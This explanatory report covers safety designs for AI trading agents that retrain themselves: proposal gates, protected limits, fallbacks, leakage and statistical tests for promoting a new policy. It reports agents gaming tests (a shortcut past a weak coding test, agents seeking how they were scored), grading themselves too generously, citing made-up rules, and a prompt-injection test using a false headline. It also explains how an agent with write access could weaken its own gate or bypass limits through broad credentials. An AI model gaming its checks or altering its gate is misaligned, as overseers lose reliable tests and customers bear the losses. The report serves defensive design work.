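# Safety architectures for AI trading agents that retrain themselves

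## How a self-retraining trading agent works and what guards it

An AI trading agent is a program that reads market information, decides what to buy or sell, and sends the orders to a broker or an exchange. Many recent agents make these decisions with a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on vast amounts of text. Some agents, called self-retraining agents, also review their own trades, look for what went wrong, and rewrite the instructions, settings or model they will use the next day.

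People build trading agents that retrain themselves because markets change, and a rule that made money last year may lose it this year. But a few weeks of trades are thin evidence. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvolveTrade* that a loss may come from a bad rule or an unavoidable shock, and a gain may be luck. An agent that learns the wrong lesson from a lucky gain can be trading on it by the next morning. One safeguard is to test each new rule before the agent trades on it, and to keep a simpler fallback in reserve.

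A trading agent's policy is whatever maps market information to orders, whether that is model weights, parameters, prompts, strategy files or code. The incumbent is the policy that currently directs capital. The proposer is the part of the system that writes a possible replacement, called the candidate, and the gate is the fixed procedure that decides whether the candidate replaces the incumbent. That replacement is called a promotion, or a false promotion if the candidate is not actually better. The fallback policy is a simple, trusted policy, such as selling everything and holding cash, that takes over when the active policy fails a check or hits a loss limit. The invariant core is the set of rules, limits and code that the agent cannot change.

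### What counts as retraining

A trading agent retrains itself when it changes its own policy, not when it reacts to prices. In *AllPath*, Zhang (2026) published a self-revising agent with a sample strategy file that contains a rule to sell a whole holding of Nvidia shares if the price falls below $170. If the agent sells at $169, it is following its existing policy. If it reviews its week and changes the threshold to $180, it has retrained itself, even if it places no order for a month. Similarly, an LLM with a fixed prompt may buy on Monday and sell on Tuesday because the news changed, without any change to its policy.

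An agent can retrain four different things, and they differ in how much a reviewer can see.

- Model weights are the numbers inside a neural network, often billions of them. Training shifts many at once, so nobody can read off what changed, and only the model's behaviour gives it away. Kim and colleagues mention FLAG-Trader and AlphaQuanter, two research systems that learn in this general way, though before deployment.
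- Numerical parameters are a handful of settings in a rule whose form stays fixed, such as the number of days in a moving average. A person can read the change at a glance. A computer can also try thousands of settings in an afternoon, which causes trouble of its own.
- Prompts and strategy files are text. EvolveTrade, the system that Kim and colleagues built, rewrites the agent's whole prompt at set intervals and leaves the underlying model alone. Notes that an agent keeps for itself belong here too, if it reads them before it trades.
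- Source code reaches furthest, because the program that sends orders may also hold the risk limits. Feng, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing*, count both prompts and code among the instructions a self-evolving system may revise, but in their own system, STEWARD, the agent can only add to marked parts of some prompts.

### The update cycle

Suppose an agent with $100,000 buys shares in a rising trend and sells any that fall 5% below the purchase price. After the market closes, code records each order, the price at which the broker filled it, and the information available to the policy when it made the decision. The agent then looks for problems in its trading records. If it finds that six of its last ten losing trades hit the 5% limit and the shares recovered within the week, it proposes a candidate strategy file that is identical to the old one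 except that the limit is 8%.

The gate then simulates the candidate and the incumbent on the same market data, with the same trading costs, over a period the proposer has not seen, and compares the results with thresholds fixed beforehand. Either a person approves the candidate after reading the change and the test results, or code approves it by applying the thresholds. On release, the candidate gets a version number and becomes the incumbent at the next market open, perhaps with a small part of the capital at first. The old file stays in storage.

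From then on, code monitors the account and compares live results with what the operator expected from the test. If losses reach a set limit, a circuit breaker (a rule in code that halts trading, sells positions or withdraws the agent's autonomy) trips. The system then reverts to the previous version or the fallback policy. Reverting does not recover the losses, since a broker does not undo a filled order because the rule behind it was mistaken.

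Real systems leave out some of these parts. Zhang's agent reviews itself every night on a paper account (a simulated account fed by live prices), but its gate checks the integrity of the revised file, not whether the revision would have made money. EvolveTrade has no gate between rewriting and use, so the new prompt goes straight into the next batch of trading days. Kim and colleagues tested it in simulation on 15 large US stocks plus cash, alongside an agent with the same tools and a fixed prompt. Using GPT-5-mini, the self-revising agent returned 5.1% in January 2025 against 3.3% for the fixed one, and 6.8% against 4.9% in September 2025. In April 2025, when the market dropped sharply and recovered, the self-revising agent lost 6.6% and the fixed one lost 4.7%. Three separate months are too few to establish whether rewriting helps overall, but they show that a rewritten prompt can do worse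 than a fixed one.

### How a test scores a policy

A backtest is a simulation of a policy on historical market data. It is only informative if the data are out-of-sample, meaning that nobody used them to build the policy. A holdout is a fixed set of such data that the operator reserves for testing. Two numbers usually summarise the result. The Sharpe ratio measures return per unit of fluctuation; with monthly data it is

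Sharpe ratio = √12 × (mean monthly return − monthly risk-free rate) ÷ standard deviation of monthly returns

where the √12 converts the monthly figure to a yearly one. Drawdown is the fall in the account's value from its highest point so far.

Suppose the proposer used data up to December, and the gate tests the candidate on the next six months:

| Month | Return | Account value | Drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
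| January | +4% | $104,000 | 0% |
| February | +2% | $106,080 | 0% |
| March | −5% | $100,776 | 5.0% |
| April | −3% | $97,753 | 7.9% |
| May | +6% | $103,618 | 2.3% |
| June | +2% | $105,690 | 0.4% |

The mean return is 1% a month and the standard deviation is 4.2%. With a risk-free rate of 0.25% a month, the Sharpe ratio is √12 × 0.75 ÷ 4.2, or about 0.62. The maximum drawdown is 7.9%. Swapping April and May would leave the Sharpe ratio unchanged but reduce the maximum drawdown to 5%, because the two losses would no longer be consecutive. A gate that checks only the Sharpe ratio would give both histories the same result, even though an investor with a 7% loss limit would have stopped trading only in the original one.

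If somebody looks at the table, adds the rule "hold cash in April", and runs the test again, the Sharpe ratio rises from 0.62 to 1.19. The rule is based only on the test results, not on any knowledge of markets. This is called leakage, which means that information from the test period has reached the policy before the test.

The yearly conversion can also make results from a short period look better than they are. In September 2025, a good month for shares, EvolveTrade's Sharpe ratio was 8.43, but an S&P 500 index fund's was 8.22.

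### Customers' money in 2026

Retail brokers gave AI agents access to accounts in the spring of 2026. Moomoo did so in April, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. Robinhood followed in May with separate accounts that customers can connect to an outside agent such as Anthropic's Claude. The connection uses an open standard for linking agents to other services, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. Public, SoFi, Coinbase, Webull and eToro also give agents access. At the end of September, Robinhood began offering agents inside its own app to all of its roughly 29 million customers, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026).

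Growth has been quick from a small base. The Information put the number of agent accounts at Robinhood above 70,000 in early July, with customers treating them mostly as experiments and some using them for research more than for trading. By 27 October about 200,000 customers had opened one, and their agents had traded over $1.6 billion in total, according to the third-quarter results of Robinhood (2026). That is 0.7% of its funded customers, and about $8,000 of trades per customer over five months. (Roberts also gives a figure of nearly 30 million agent transactions a day. Most of those can hardly be trades, given the $1.6 billion, and probably include requests for prices and balances.)

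By contrast, Charles Schwab and JPMorgan Chase block outside agents that try to log in as the customer, and Citigroup and Bank of America have similar limits (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*). Schwab does let LLMs connect through a channel it controls, and some clients trade that way, but the models cannot move money.

If an agent loses money, the customer bears the loss. Finder, a comparison site, read the disclosures of Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull and found that all five place the risk of investment decisions on the customer. Robinhood (2026) wrote in its announcement of agent accounts that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these AI agents". The insurance that protects US brokerage customers covers assets that go missing when a broker fails, not losses from an agent's bad trades. The law is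 still developing. Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission for its view of trading by AI agents, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*. The UK regulator holds regulated firms responsible for compliance whether they build an AI system or buy it, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*.

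The brokers' guardrails are separate accounts, caps on trade size, and a notification for each trade. According to a later Finder guide, Robinhood customers must also approve each trade unless they switch approval off. These measures limit how much an agent can lose, but they do not test a changed policy before it trades. SoFi's Composer comes close to doing so by letting customers backtest their rules before turning them on.

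Reported results are poor or anecdotal. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest real-money record, in which 16.2% of 3,505 customer-funded accounts trading cryptocurrency finished a 21-day run in profit. One 19-year-old told the Wall Street Journal that his agent had turned $3,000 into $8,000 within months. The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* describes a software engineer whose agent made about 7% in 30 days on simulated money, with drawdowns of up to 22%, and lost all of the roughly $30 in real money that he gave it for prediction markets.

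Most of these agents have not been shown to retrain themselves. The 3,505 cryptocurrency accounts in the 21-day run that Barton and colleagues describe all used the same frozen model. Robinhood's "Loops", in which an agent checks the market every morning and trades if the customer's conditions hold, follow a fixed policy on a schedule. Roberts describes Loops as part of the launch, but Finder's guide lists them as coming soon. The evidence from real-money trading therefore mostly concerns agents that do not rewrite themselves. Zhang, Feng and Kim, with their colleagues, studied agents that do, but in paper-trading accounts or simulation.

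### The case for the architecture, in seven premises

This report examines the claim that a gate and a fallback policy make it reasonably safe to let a self-retraining agent direct capital. The claim depends on seven premises.

1. The agent cannot alter the gate, the limits or the fallback policy. Otherwise a candidate could pass because the threshold had moved.
2. A pass on unseen data indicates a better policy. If the candidate above scores 0.62 and the incumbent 0.40 over the same six months, the difference has to reflect the policies and not the luck of those months.
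3. This stays true after many attempts. An agent that proposes a change every trading night makes about 250 a year. If each worthless candidate had a 5% chance of passing by luck, a year of worthless candidates would yield about a dozen false promotions.
4. The tested market regimes resemble those to come. A regime is a period in which returns, volatility and correlations behave in a broadly stable way, and a policy can only show its worth in the ones the test contains.
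5. Results survive real orders at full size. A backtest typically fills orders at recorded prices, whereas a large real order moves the price against the buyer or seller, an effect known as market impact.
6. If a policy fails, the fallback policy takes over in time and loses less. A breaker set at a 10% drawdown trips when a $100,000 account that has never been higher falls to $90,000. The premise requires the sales to go through near that value, and the fallback to do better from there than the suspended policy would have done.
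7. Software, data and broker behave as the tests assumed. Prices arrive on time, the file that passed the gate is the file that trades, and the broker executes each order once.

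## What the agent may change and what it may not

A gate is of little use if the agent can rewrite it, so premise 1 depends on the invariant core. In a trading agent, the core should hold the loss limits, the fallback policy, the gate with its thresholds and test data, and the code that turns decisions into orders. The agent may revise the rest, such as its prompts or the settings of a trading rule. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that researchers report what an agent can change, what triggers a change, and which historical period it learns from.

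Agents can become less safe as they revise themselves. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports such declines whether the agent changed its model, memory, tools or workflow. For one agent that operates a computer through the screen, the rate of completing unsafe tasks rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. Agents that had gathered experience only on harmless tasks also became easier to attack. This evidence comes from text, code and computer-use tasks, not trading.

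### Three ways to protect the core

The simplest protection is a sentence in the prompt, such as "do not change the loss limits". But an LLM may misread or ignore it, and self-retraining often changes the prompt itself. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompts were unreliable in tests before a 21-day run with customers' money. In 57% of sell decisions, the agents cited rules they had made up, such as "Hierarchy rule #2". Rewording the prompt cut this to 3%. Moving a sentence about the 2.3% trading fee from the eighth paragraph to the first raised the share of reasoning records that mentioned the fee from 3% to 74%.

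A stronger protection is a check on each proposed change. Code or a reviewer compares the old version with the new one and rejects anything that touches the core. Zhang's agent has such a check, which rejects any revision to the field that sets whether a rule may trade without approval. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own source code, with a panel of LLMs reviewing each change. By August 2026 its longest-running copy had made 1,522 reviewed attempts to edit itself, and the panel had blocked 63.5% of the recent ones. That figure doesn't show how many bad changes got through, and the reviewers can share the agent's blind spots. A check also catches only the dangers its designer thought of. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) makes the same point more generally, that passing a check shows compliance with the controls it contains,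 which may leave out some of what the user needs.

The third protection is a proposal format that gives the agent no way to refer to the protected parts. It works like a form with a drop-down list. If the list contains six prompts and no loss limit, the agent has nowhere to enter a new loss limit, however good its argument. The format is stronger than a check because the designer lists what may change, so anything the designer forgets stays protected. A check would require the designer to foresee everything that may not change, and the agent could change whatever was missed.

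The price is that the format also rules out some useful repairs. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, argue that many faults lie in the program around the model, where no change to a prompt can reach them. Their system rewrites that program, and it raised an agent's average score on four office tasks from 0.25 to 0.61. (The same four tasks served as the examples to fix and as the test, so the gain may not carry over to other tasks.)

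The format also does not restrict the content of a permitted change. If an agent can add a line to its own prompt, that line can lead it to buy different shares, or more of them, within the limits.

### How STEWARD divides the system

Feng and colleagues built STEWARD around a restricted proposal format. Its nine LLM agents trade US shares and funds in a paper account, with no human involvement in the trading decisions.

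| Part | Job | Can a self-made change reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| News, Earnings, Macro and Technical Analysts | Report on news, company filings, economic data and prices | Yes |
| Portfolio Manager | Sets the share of the account to hold in each stock | Yes |
| Evening Analyst | Reviews the day's trades and missed chances | Yes |
| Risk Manager | Approves, shrinks or rejects the plan | No |
| Position Reviewer | Decides whether to keep or sell current holdings | No |
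| Meta Reflector | Proposes changes each quarter | No |
| Code | Sizes orders, enforces limits, measures returns, runs the gate | No |

Suppose the Portfolio Manager asks to put 20% of a $100,000 account, the maximum its decision format accepts, into a stock priced at $100 a share. Code then attaches a stop, a standing order to sell if the price falls to a set level. If the agents have not chosen that level, the code sets it below the purchase price by twice the stock's average daily price range. With a range of $4, the stop is at $92. The code also limits the planned loss at the stop to 0.5% of the account, or $500. Each share would lose $8, so the code buys 62 shares for $6,200 instead of the $20,000 requested.

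Further rules block any purchase that would need borrowed money, put more than 20% of the account in one stock or 40% in one sector, or take total holdings above 90%. They also block all purchases after a 3% loss in a day. The code sends only plans that pass these rules to the Risk Manager, which can shrink or reject them. If the Risk Manager doesn't answer, STEWARD drops the plan.

Feng and colleagues tested whether hostile text could get past this structure. They inserted one of three messages, such as a false headline promising a 300% gain, into the recorded inputs of ten mornings. The Portfolio Manager never followed the instruction in the 30 replays that gave it the message directly. Three messages are a small sample of what an attacker could write, but the limits in code would still have applied if the Portfolio Manager had followed the instruction.

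### Grades and proposals

STEWARD grades its recent trades every evening and stores the grades in a memory that the Portfolio Manager reads the next morning. Every quarter, it may also change its prompts based on its results.

Code measures the returns, because agents tend to grade themselves generously. The Evening Analyst rated 134 of 163 sales as correct. But the holdings the agents chose to sell had gained only $800 by the time of sale, and would have gained another $19,900 by the end of the study. An agent that learned only from its own grades would have kept selling too early.

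The separation is incomplete, however. The Evening Analyst still labels purchases as right or wrong and assigns a cause to each mistake, and code only counts these labels before passing them on. The Evening Analyst's prompt is one of the six that can change, so a change the agent makes to it could alter the labels used to judge the next change.

At the end of each quarter, the Meta Reflector reads a summary of the last 90 days along with the six editable prompts. It can propose up to three "learnings", each of which adds one line to a marked section of a prompt or removes a line added earlier. It must justify each with a number from the summary. The gate then applies twelve fixed rules, which Feng and colleagues call invariants. The main ones are:

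- The learning must target one of the six prompts, and the text that people wrote stays as it is.
- It must fit on one line of at most 300 characters (200 in the first cycle).
- It must not contain words such as "never", "always" or "override".
- It must not be a near-copy. The gate rejects a learning if the words it shares with an existing one make up at least 60% of all the distinct words in the two.
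- Each prompt holds at most ten learnings, after which the oldest drops out, and at most three prompts change in a quarter.
- The gate logs every decision with its reason and saves the quarter's changes together, so that an operator can undo them in one step.

None of these rules concerns trading results. The instruction "Treat stops as optional in a strong rally" contains no forbidden word and would pass. Code places the stops, so the instruction would not remove them, but it might change which shares the Portfolio Manager requests.

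### Two quarterly cycles

The first cycle ran at the end of June, after 52 trading days. The Evening Analyst had labelled 20 purchases as wrong, 14 of them for the same reason: the Portfolio Manager had bought despite a strong warning in the news. The Meta Reflector proposed buying less after such a warning. The gate withheld the learning because it was 282 characters long and the limit was then 200.

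Feng and colleagues then tested the withheld learning by replay. They ran the Portfolio Manager on recorded mornings with and without the learning in its prompt, keeping everything else the same. On the ten mornings with bad purchases, the unchanged prompt proposed ten of those shares again. Adding the learning changed the weights of eight of them by no more than one percentage point. A share's weight typically differed by 1.8 points between two runs of the unchanged prompt, so the learning had no visible effect. The combined weight of the shares it was supposed to reduce rose slightly.

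The second cycle, on 30 September, produced the only learning that STEWARD has applied. The Meta Reflector had noticed that the Evening Analyst kept listing the same missed opportunities without acting on them. Under this learning, the Evening Analyst should respond to three such evenings by recommending buying or waiting, or by naming the obstacle.

In two replays of each of ten evenings when the learning applied, the Evening Analyst followed it in 5 of 20 runs. It never behaved that way with the old prompt, or on four control evenings when the learning did not apply. If the learning had made no difference, the chance that all five cases would occur in runs with the learning would be about 2%, treating the runs as independent. They are not quite independent, because each evening appears twice. But the Evening Analyst mentioned no more of the recurring missed shares than before, 25 of 64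 against 26. The learning relied on a count of earlier misses, which the Evening Analyst's input did not include. Adding the count requires a change to the code, so this is a small example of the fault that Cai and colleagues describe.

### Syntactic and semantic gates

STEWARD's gate is syntactic, meaning that it tests whether a change is well formed and permitted. Code can check this from the proposal alone. A semantic gate tests whether the change alters the agent's decisions and whether it improves them, which requires running the changed policy.

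The two cycles show that the gate can block or pass a learning for reasons unrelated to whether it works. The gate blocked the first learning, which was ineffective, for being 82 characters too long. The operators later raised the limit to 300 characters, which the same learning would have met. The second learning passed every rule even though it relied on information the agent did not have.

A reviewer who only reads a code change can also miss faults. Cai and colleagues point out that some errors appear only when a program runs, for example when two parts interfere. MOSS therefore runs each candidate several times on the tasks that went wrong, in copies isolated from the live system.

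Replay can show that decisions changed, but Feng and colleagues acknowledge that 14 to 20 replayed inputs cannot show which version would earn more. They propose adding a replay scored on market outcomes to the gate. In both cycles so far, replay ran after the gate had decided.

A semantic gate also needs a good measure of "better". When Razzhigaev and colleagues audited their agent's 387 passes on a coding benchmark, they found one in which the agent had used a shortcut to pass a weak test without finishing the task. A trading gate that counted winning trades would have a similar weakness. A candidate with nine gains of $100 and one loss of $1,500 would win 90% of its trades but lose $600 overall.

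### What the core can and cannot limit

Even if the core stays intact, a permitted change can lose money. Suppose a learning steers the Portfolio Manager towards semiconductor shares, and it buys six positions of $6,200 like the one above, for a total of $37,200. This is within the 40% sector limit. If all six sell at their stop prices, the account loses about $3,000. If prices fall straight past the stops and the shares lose 24.6%, as a semiconductor fund did between 22 June and 29 July 2026, the account loses about $9,150. The Portfolio Manager can start buying again once the daily limit allows.

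In the live test, STEWARD's agents avoided that fall because they had sold their semiconductor holdings in May, and the account lost only 0.3% over those weeks. But the agents sold on their own judgement, which a self-made change can alter, and the 3% daily circuit breaker never had to sell the portfolio.

Over 102 trading days, from 8 April to 10 September, the account returned 5.0%. SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies, returned 12.4%. STEWARD had only 56% of its money invested on average, partly because 180 of its 492 orders expired or were cancelled. A mix of 56% SPY and 44% US Treasury bills would have returned 7.5% with a maximum drawdown of 2.5%, while STEWARD's maximum drawdown was 6.0%. This was a paper account, so its orders could not move prices. The results are no evidence that changing the prompts improved returns, because the only learning STEWARD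 applied came 20 days after the test ended.

To test the core on its own, Feng and colleagues ran a backtest covering 2015 to 2026 without an LLM. Each week a program bought ten stocks at random from a list of 80, with or without STEWARD's stops, limits and circuit breaker. They repeated this with 50 random sequences.

| Entry method | Maximum drawdown without the core | With the core | Yearly return without the core | With the core |
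|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random stocks (median of 50 runs) | 37% | 28% | 17% | 14% |
| Recent winners | 61% | 33% | 61% | 41% |

The core reduced the maximum drawdown in all 50 random runs. Part of the benefit comes from holding more cash, since keeping 10% out of the market would by itself cut a 37% drawdown to roughly 33%. The yearly returns are inflated because the list contains stocks chosen in 2026, so only the differences between versions are informative.

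Random buying is a reasonable stand-in for an agent that has learned nothing useful, but an agent that concentrates on the wrong shares can do worse. When the program bought recent winners, it still lost 27% in the 2026 semiconductor fall with the full core in place, compared with 46% without it. A learning that the Portfolio Manager should buy recent winners could pass STEWARD's gate.

Feng and colleagues list the main limits of their evidence: one configuration, one rising market, and two quarterly cycles with one applied change. For premise 1, the design blocks proposals aimed at the core, but the live record doesn't test this because only two proposals reached the gate and neither was of that kind.

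### Keeping the gate out of reach

A proposal format protects the core only if the agent cannot change the core any other way. The list of permitted targets is stored in a file, and a program that can write to that file can add the Risk Manager to the list. The gate therefore needs its own data, code and credentials, which the agent cannot use.

If the agent can read the test data, it can write a rule to fit them, such as "hold cash in April" in the earlier example. If it can also write to the data, it can delete the month in which its candidate loses money. *Hyperagents* (2026), a study of agents that modify themselves, kept the test tasks away from the agents for this reason. In 2026, AI agents under test sought information about how they were scored, so access controls should keep the agent away from the test data.

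The gate's code needs the same protection. An agent that can edit it can weaken the gate without switching it off, for example by lowering the required Sharpe ratio from 0.5 to 0.3, and every later test will look normal. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues more broadly that an agent that controls which changes it accepts can keep performing well in the short term while later corrections become less effective. In *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026) accordingly let a candidate revise its own provisional checks but not the final assessment.

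The controls that stop or replace the agent also belong outside it. In MOSS, a separate program installs the new version, checks that it is running properly, and, if it isn't, restores the last good version from the program's own records. In Ouroboros, the agent cannot raise its own spending limit, and a supervising program handles the stop command before it reaches the agent.

Credentials are the passwords and keys that let a program act on an account. If a candidate written as code has a broker key that allows any order, it can send orders directly and bypass every limit in the core. The cryptocurrency agents that Barton and colleagues studied had a narrower key that let them exchange one token for another, but not withdraw money or change their own settings. Separate code enforced the maximum trade size. This arrangement was used with real money, but not with agents that could rewrite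 themselves.

Keys with narrow permissions matter more when an agent writes its own code, because it may build a tool that its designers never planned for. Wei and colleagues state the principle that "creating capabilities must not confer authority". An agent that writes a tool for trading options should still need permission to trade them, granted by a person or by fixed code outside the agent.

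Even complete separation does not stop an agent from learning how to pass. Wei and colleagues note that protecting the final assessment does not prevent gaming, and *Hyperagents*, which describes a self-modifying system, makes the same point about the scores its agents train on. Each pass or fail result from a gate gives the proposer a hint about the test data, even if the proposer never sees the prices.

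## Testing one new policy on unseen data

Premise 2 is that a candidate that passes on unseen data is a better policy. Even in the simplest case, where the gate tests a single candidate once, a pass can be misleading because the policy had already seen some of the data or because the test was too short to distinguish skill from luck.

### Holdouts, walk-forward tests and purging

The standard test is a chronological holdout. The operator splits the market history at a date, builds the policy on the earlier part and scores it on the later part. Choosing test days at random would make the test too easy, because training data from Monday and Wednesday contain a lot of information about Tuesday.

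Walk-forward testing repeats the train-test split at successively later dates. The system might train on January to March and test on April to June, then train on April to June and test on July to September. Because the system retrains each time, each score is for a different policy. A walk-forward test therefore measures whether the agent's retraining method tends to work, whereas a holdout measures one candidate policy.

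Test data can leak into training even when the two are split cleanly by date. Suppose a policy learns from examples that pair each day's market data with the return over the next ten trading days. The example for 31 December then includes prices from the first half of January, so if the test starts in January, the policy has trained on part of it. Purging removes every training example whose outcome overlaps the test period, which here means those from the last ten trading days of December. If an agent learns from its own notes, they need purging too, because a note that shares bought on 20 December had recovered by mid-January also contains information from the test period.

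Nguyen, Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *AlgoXpert Alpha Research Framework*, combine these methods to test a policy that trades the US dollar against the Japanese yen. They chose its settings using data from 2022 and 2023, then ran three walk-forward windows in 2024, each with a five-day gap between training and testing. They kept 2025 as a holdout, with no further tuning. Each test window started with no open positions, so profits from earlier trades could not count towards the score.

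The thresholds, fixed before the holdout was opened, included a Sharpe ratio of at least 2, a maximum drawdown below 7% and at least five trades a day. The policy passed two of the three walk-forward windows, which was enough to continue, and then had a Sharpe ratio of 2.34 and a maximum drawdown of 4.2% in 2025.

But Nguyen and colleagues did not check the condition on trades per day. The first window had 258 trades in 60 weekdays, or 4.3 a day, which fails that condition. Only one of the three windows would then pass, and the policy would not reach the 2025 holdout. The evidence also comes entirely from simulations that assume ideal execution, and the planned tests with higher costs have not yet been run.

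### How leakage gets in

Some leaks come from the data itself. Companies and statistical offices revise their figures, so a backtest on today's database may give the policy a number that nobody had at the time. A list of shares drawn up after the test period, as in Feng and colleagues' random-buying backtest, also leaks information because it favours companies that did well.

If a policy relies on an LLM, information about the test period can also leak in through pre-training, the LLM's initial training on text. That text includes news and commentary up to a cutoff date. If the cutoff is December 2025, the text probably covers the sharp fall in US shares in April 2025 and the recovery that followed. A backtest on April 2025 may then measure how well the model recalls those events instead of how well it makes trading decisions. Splitting the price data correctly doesn't help, because the information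 is in the model's weights. Instructing the model to ignore the information isn't safe either, for the same reason that a prompt is a weak way to protect loss limits.

One remedy is a chronologically consistent model, trained only on text from before the test period. Another is to test only on dates after the LLM's training cutoff, which works until the operator switches to a newer LLM. If the cutoff moves from June 2025 to March 2026, a holdout covering the second half of 2025 is no longer unseen.

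Forward testing rules out leakage because the candidate policy runs on live prices, which didn't exist when it was trained. It trades in a paper account or runs without sending its orders. Forward testing is slow, though. During a six-month test, an agent that revises itself every trading night would write about 125 more candidates, and the conditions that prompted the first one may have passed by the end.

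### When to promote

The gate also needs a rule for turning a test result into a decision. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) provides a well-known one from reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. The user chooses a baseline level of performance and an acceptable error rate, such as 5%. The algorithm uses a fifth of the data to find one candidate policy and the rest to test it once. From the test data it calculates a lower confidence bound, a cautious estimate that exceeds the candidate's true performance at most 5% of the time. If the bound reaches the baseline, the algorithm returns the new policy. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution, and the old policy stays.

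In their experiments, the baseline was the estimated performance of the initial policy. Hu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability*, apply the same rule to a self-driving car, which adopts a new driving policy only if the lower bound exceeds the current policy's estimated performance. That comparison ignores the error in the estimate for the current policy. A trading gate can do better, because the candidate and the incumbent can run on the same days and the gate can test the difference between them. If d is the candidate's return minus the incumbent's on each of n days, the gate promotes the candidate only if

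mean of d − 1.65 × (standard deviation of d ÷ √n) > 0

Suppose the candidate beat the incumbent by an average of 0.02% a day over 250 trading days, or about five percentage points a year, and the daily differences had a standard deviation of 0.4%. The lower bound is 0.02% − 1.65 × 0.0253%, or about −0.02%, so the incumbent stays. With the same average and standard deviation, the candidate would need about 1,090 days, or 4.3 years, to pass.

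Using 1.65 assumes that the average difference follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Thomas and colleagues compared this kind of bound with two others on a toy problem in which a car must climb a hill. They found an improvement with 900 runs of the task using a bound that makes no assumption about the distribution, and with as few as 50 using a bound that estimates the distribution by resampling the data. In that task, the methods wrongly declared a policy safe less than 0.6% of the time, below the 5% allowed. Thomas and colleagues also tested the methods on a small grid puzzle and on a marketing problem with real company data, but not on trading.

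The guarantee covers a single test. Over k tests, the chance of at least one false promotion can rise to k times the chosen error rate. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) clarified this after the original paper had given a lower limit. The guarantee also assumes that the process generating the data stays the same, but markets change. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are only approximate when the process changes.

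### Changing the policy only where the evidence is clear

A candidate policy may be better than the baseline in some situations and no different in the rest. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that lets the new policy abstain and leave the decision to the baseline. The algorithm finds the policies that score close to the best on the training data. Where these policies disagree, the evidence is weak, so the new policy can abstain. The algorithm then tests the combined policy on separate data and deploys it only if the lower bound on its gain over the baseline exceeds zero.

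In trading, this would mean following the candidate only when its advantage is clear and the incumbent otherwise, so the test can need much less data. Suppose the candidate trades differently from the incumbent every day, but its changes help on only one day in five. On the other four days, they add noise to the comparison but no gain on average. Following the incumbent on exactly those days leaves the average gain unchanged and cuts the variance of the difference by about four-fifths, so the test needs only about a fifth as many days.

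Sawarni and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data, with more than 2,000 repetitions. It kept the error rate at or below 5%, and with 1,000 or more observations it found improvements more often than the 2015 method. With 500 or fewer, testing the policy that scored best in training worked better. The theory assumes independent observations and a single yes-or-no decision each time, such as whether to treat a patient. A trading agent's decisions depend on each other, since what it can sell today depends on what it bought yesterday.

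### Estimating what a new policy would have earned

Thomas and colleagues did not run the candidate to test it. They reweighted the results of the old policy. Suppose that in some situation the old policy bought half the time and the candidate would buy 80% of the time. The results of buying then count 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6 times, and the results of not buying count 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 times. For a history with many decisions, the weights multiply:

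weight = product over all decisions of (candidate's probability of the action ÷ old policy's probability of the action)

After 20 such decisions, a history in which the old policy bought every time is counted about 12,000 times, while one in which it never bought counts for almost nothing, so a few histories largely determine the estimate. By a common rule of thumb, about 470 reweighted histories provide as much information as one run of the candidate.

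This is especially difficult in trading because there is only one market history, so researchers cannot collect 470 independent versions of 2025. Many trading policies also always take the same action in the same situation. If the old policy never bought, researchers cannot estimate what buying would have earned by reweighting its results. Sawarni and colleagues therefore assume that every action had some minimum chance of occurring in the old data.

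Share prices are recorded whether or not the agent trades, whereas in medicine nobody learns how a patient would have responded to a different drug. A backtest can therefore usually calculate the candidate's result directly, without the weights. This calculation assumes that the candidate's own orders would not have changed the prices (premise 5).

### How long a test has to be

A test on data the policy has never seen can still be too short. López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd (2026) list ignoring sample length and statistical power (the chance that a good policy passes the test) among five common errors in using the Sharpe ratio.

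If daily returns are independent of each other, a Sharpe ratio measured over T years has a standard error of about 1 ÷ √T. To limit the chance of passing a worthless policy to 5%, the gate has to require a measured ratio of at least 1.645 ÷ √T. For a good policy to pass 80% of the time, its true ratio has to be another 0.842 ÷ √T higher. The number of years needed is therefore

T = ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ true Sharpe ratio)² ≈ 6.2 ÷ (true Sharpe ratio)²

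| True Sharpe ratio | Years needed for 80% power | Chance of passing a one-year test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 64% |
| 1 | 6.2 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 25 | 13% |
| 0 | – | 5% |

The six-month example at the start of this report had a Sharpe ratio of 0.62. Its standard error is about 1.4, so the result is compatible with both an excellent policy and one that loses money.

The same calculation applies to Nguyen and colleagues' walk-forward results. Over three months the standard error is about 2, so a worthless policy has a 16% chance of reaching their threshold of 2 in any one window, and a policy with a true ratio of exactly 2 misses it half the time. Their policy scored 1.36 in the middle window and 3.81 and 6.20 in the others. Chance alone could easily produce a spread that wide, though the low score may also mean, as they interpret it, that the policy is sensitive to market conditions.

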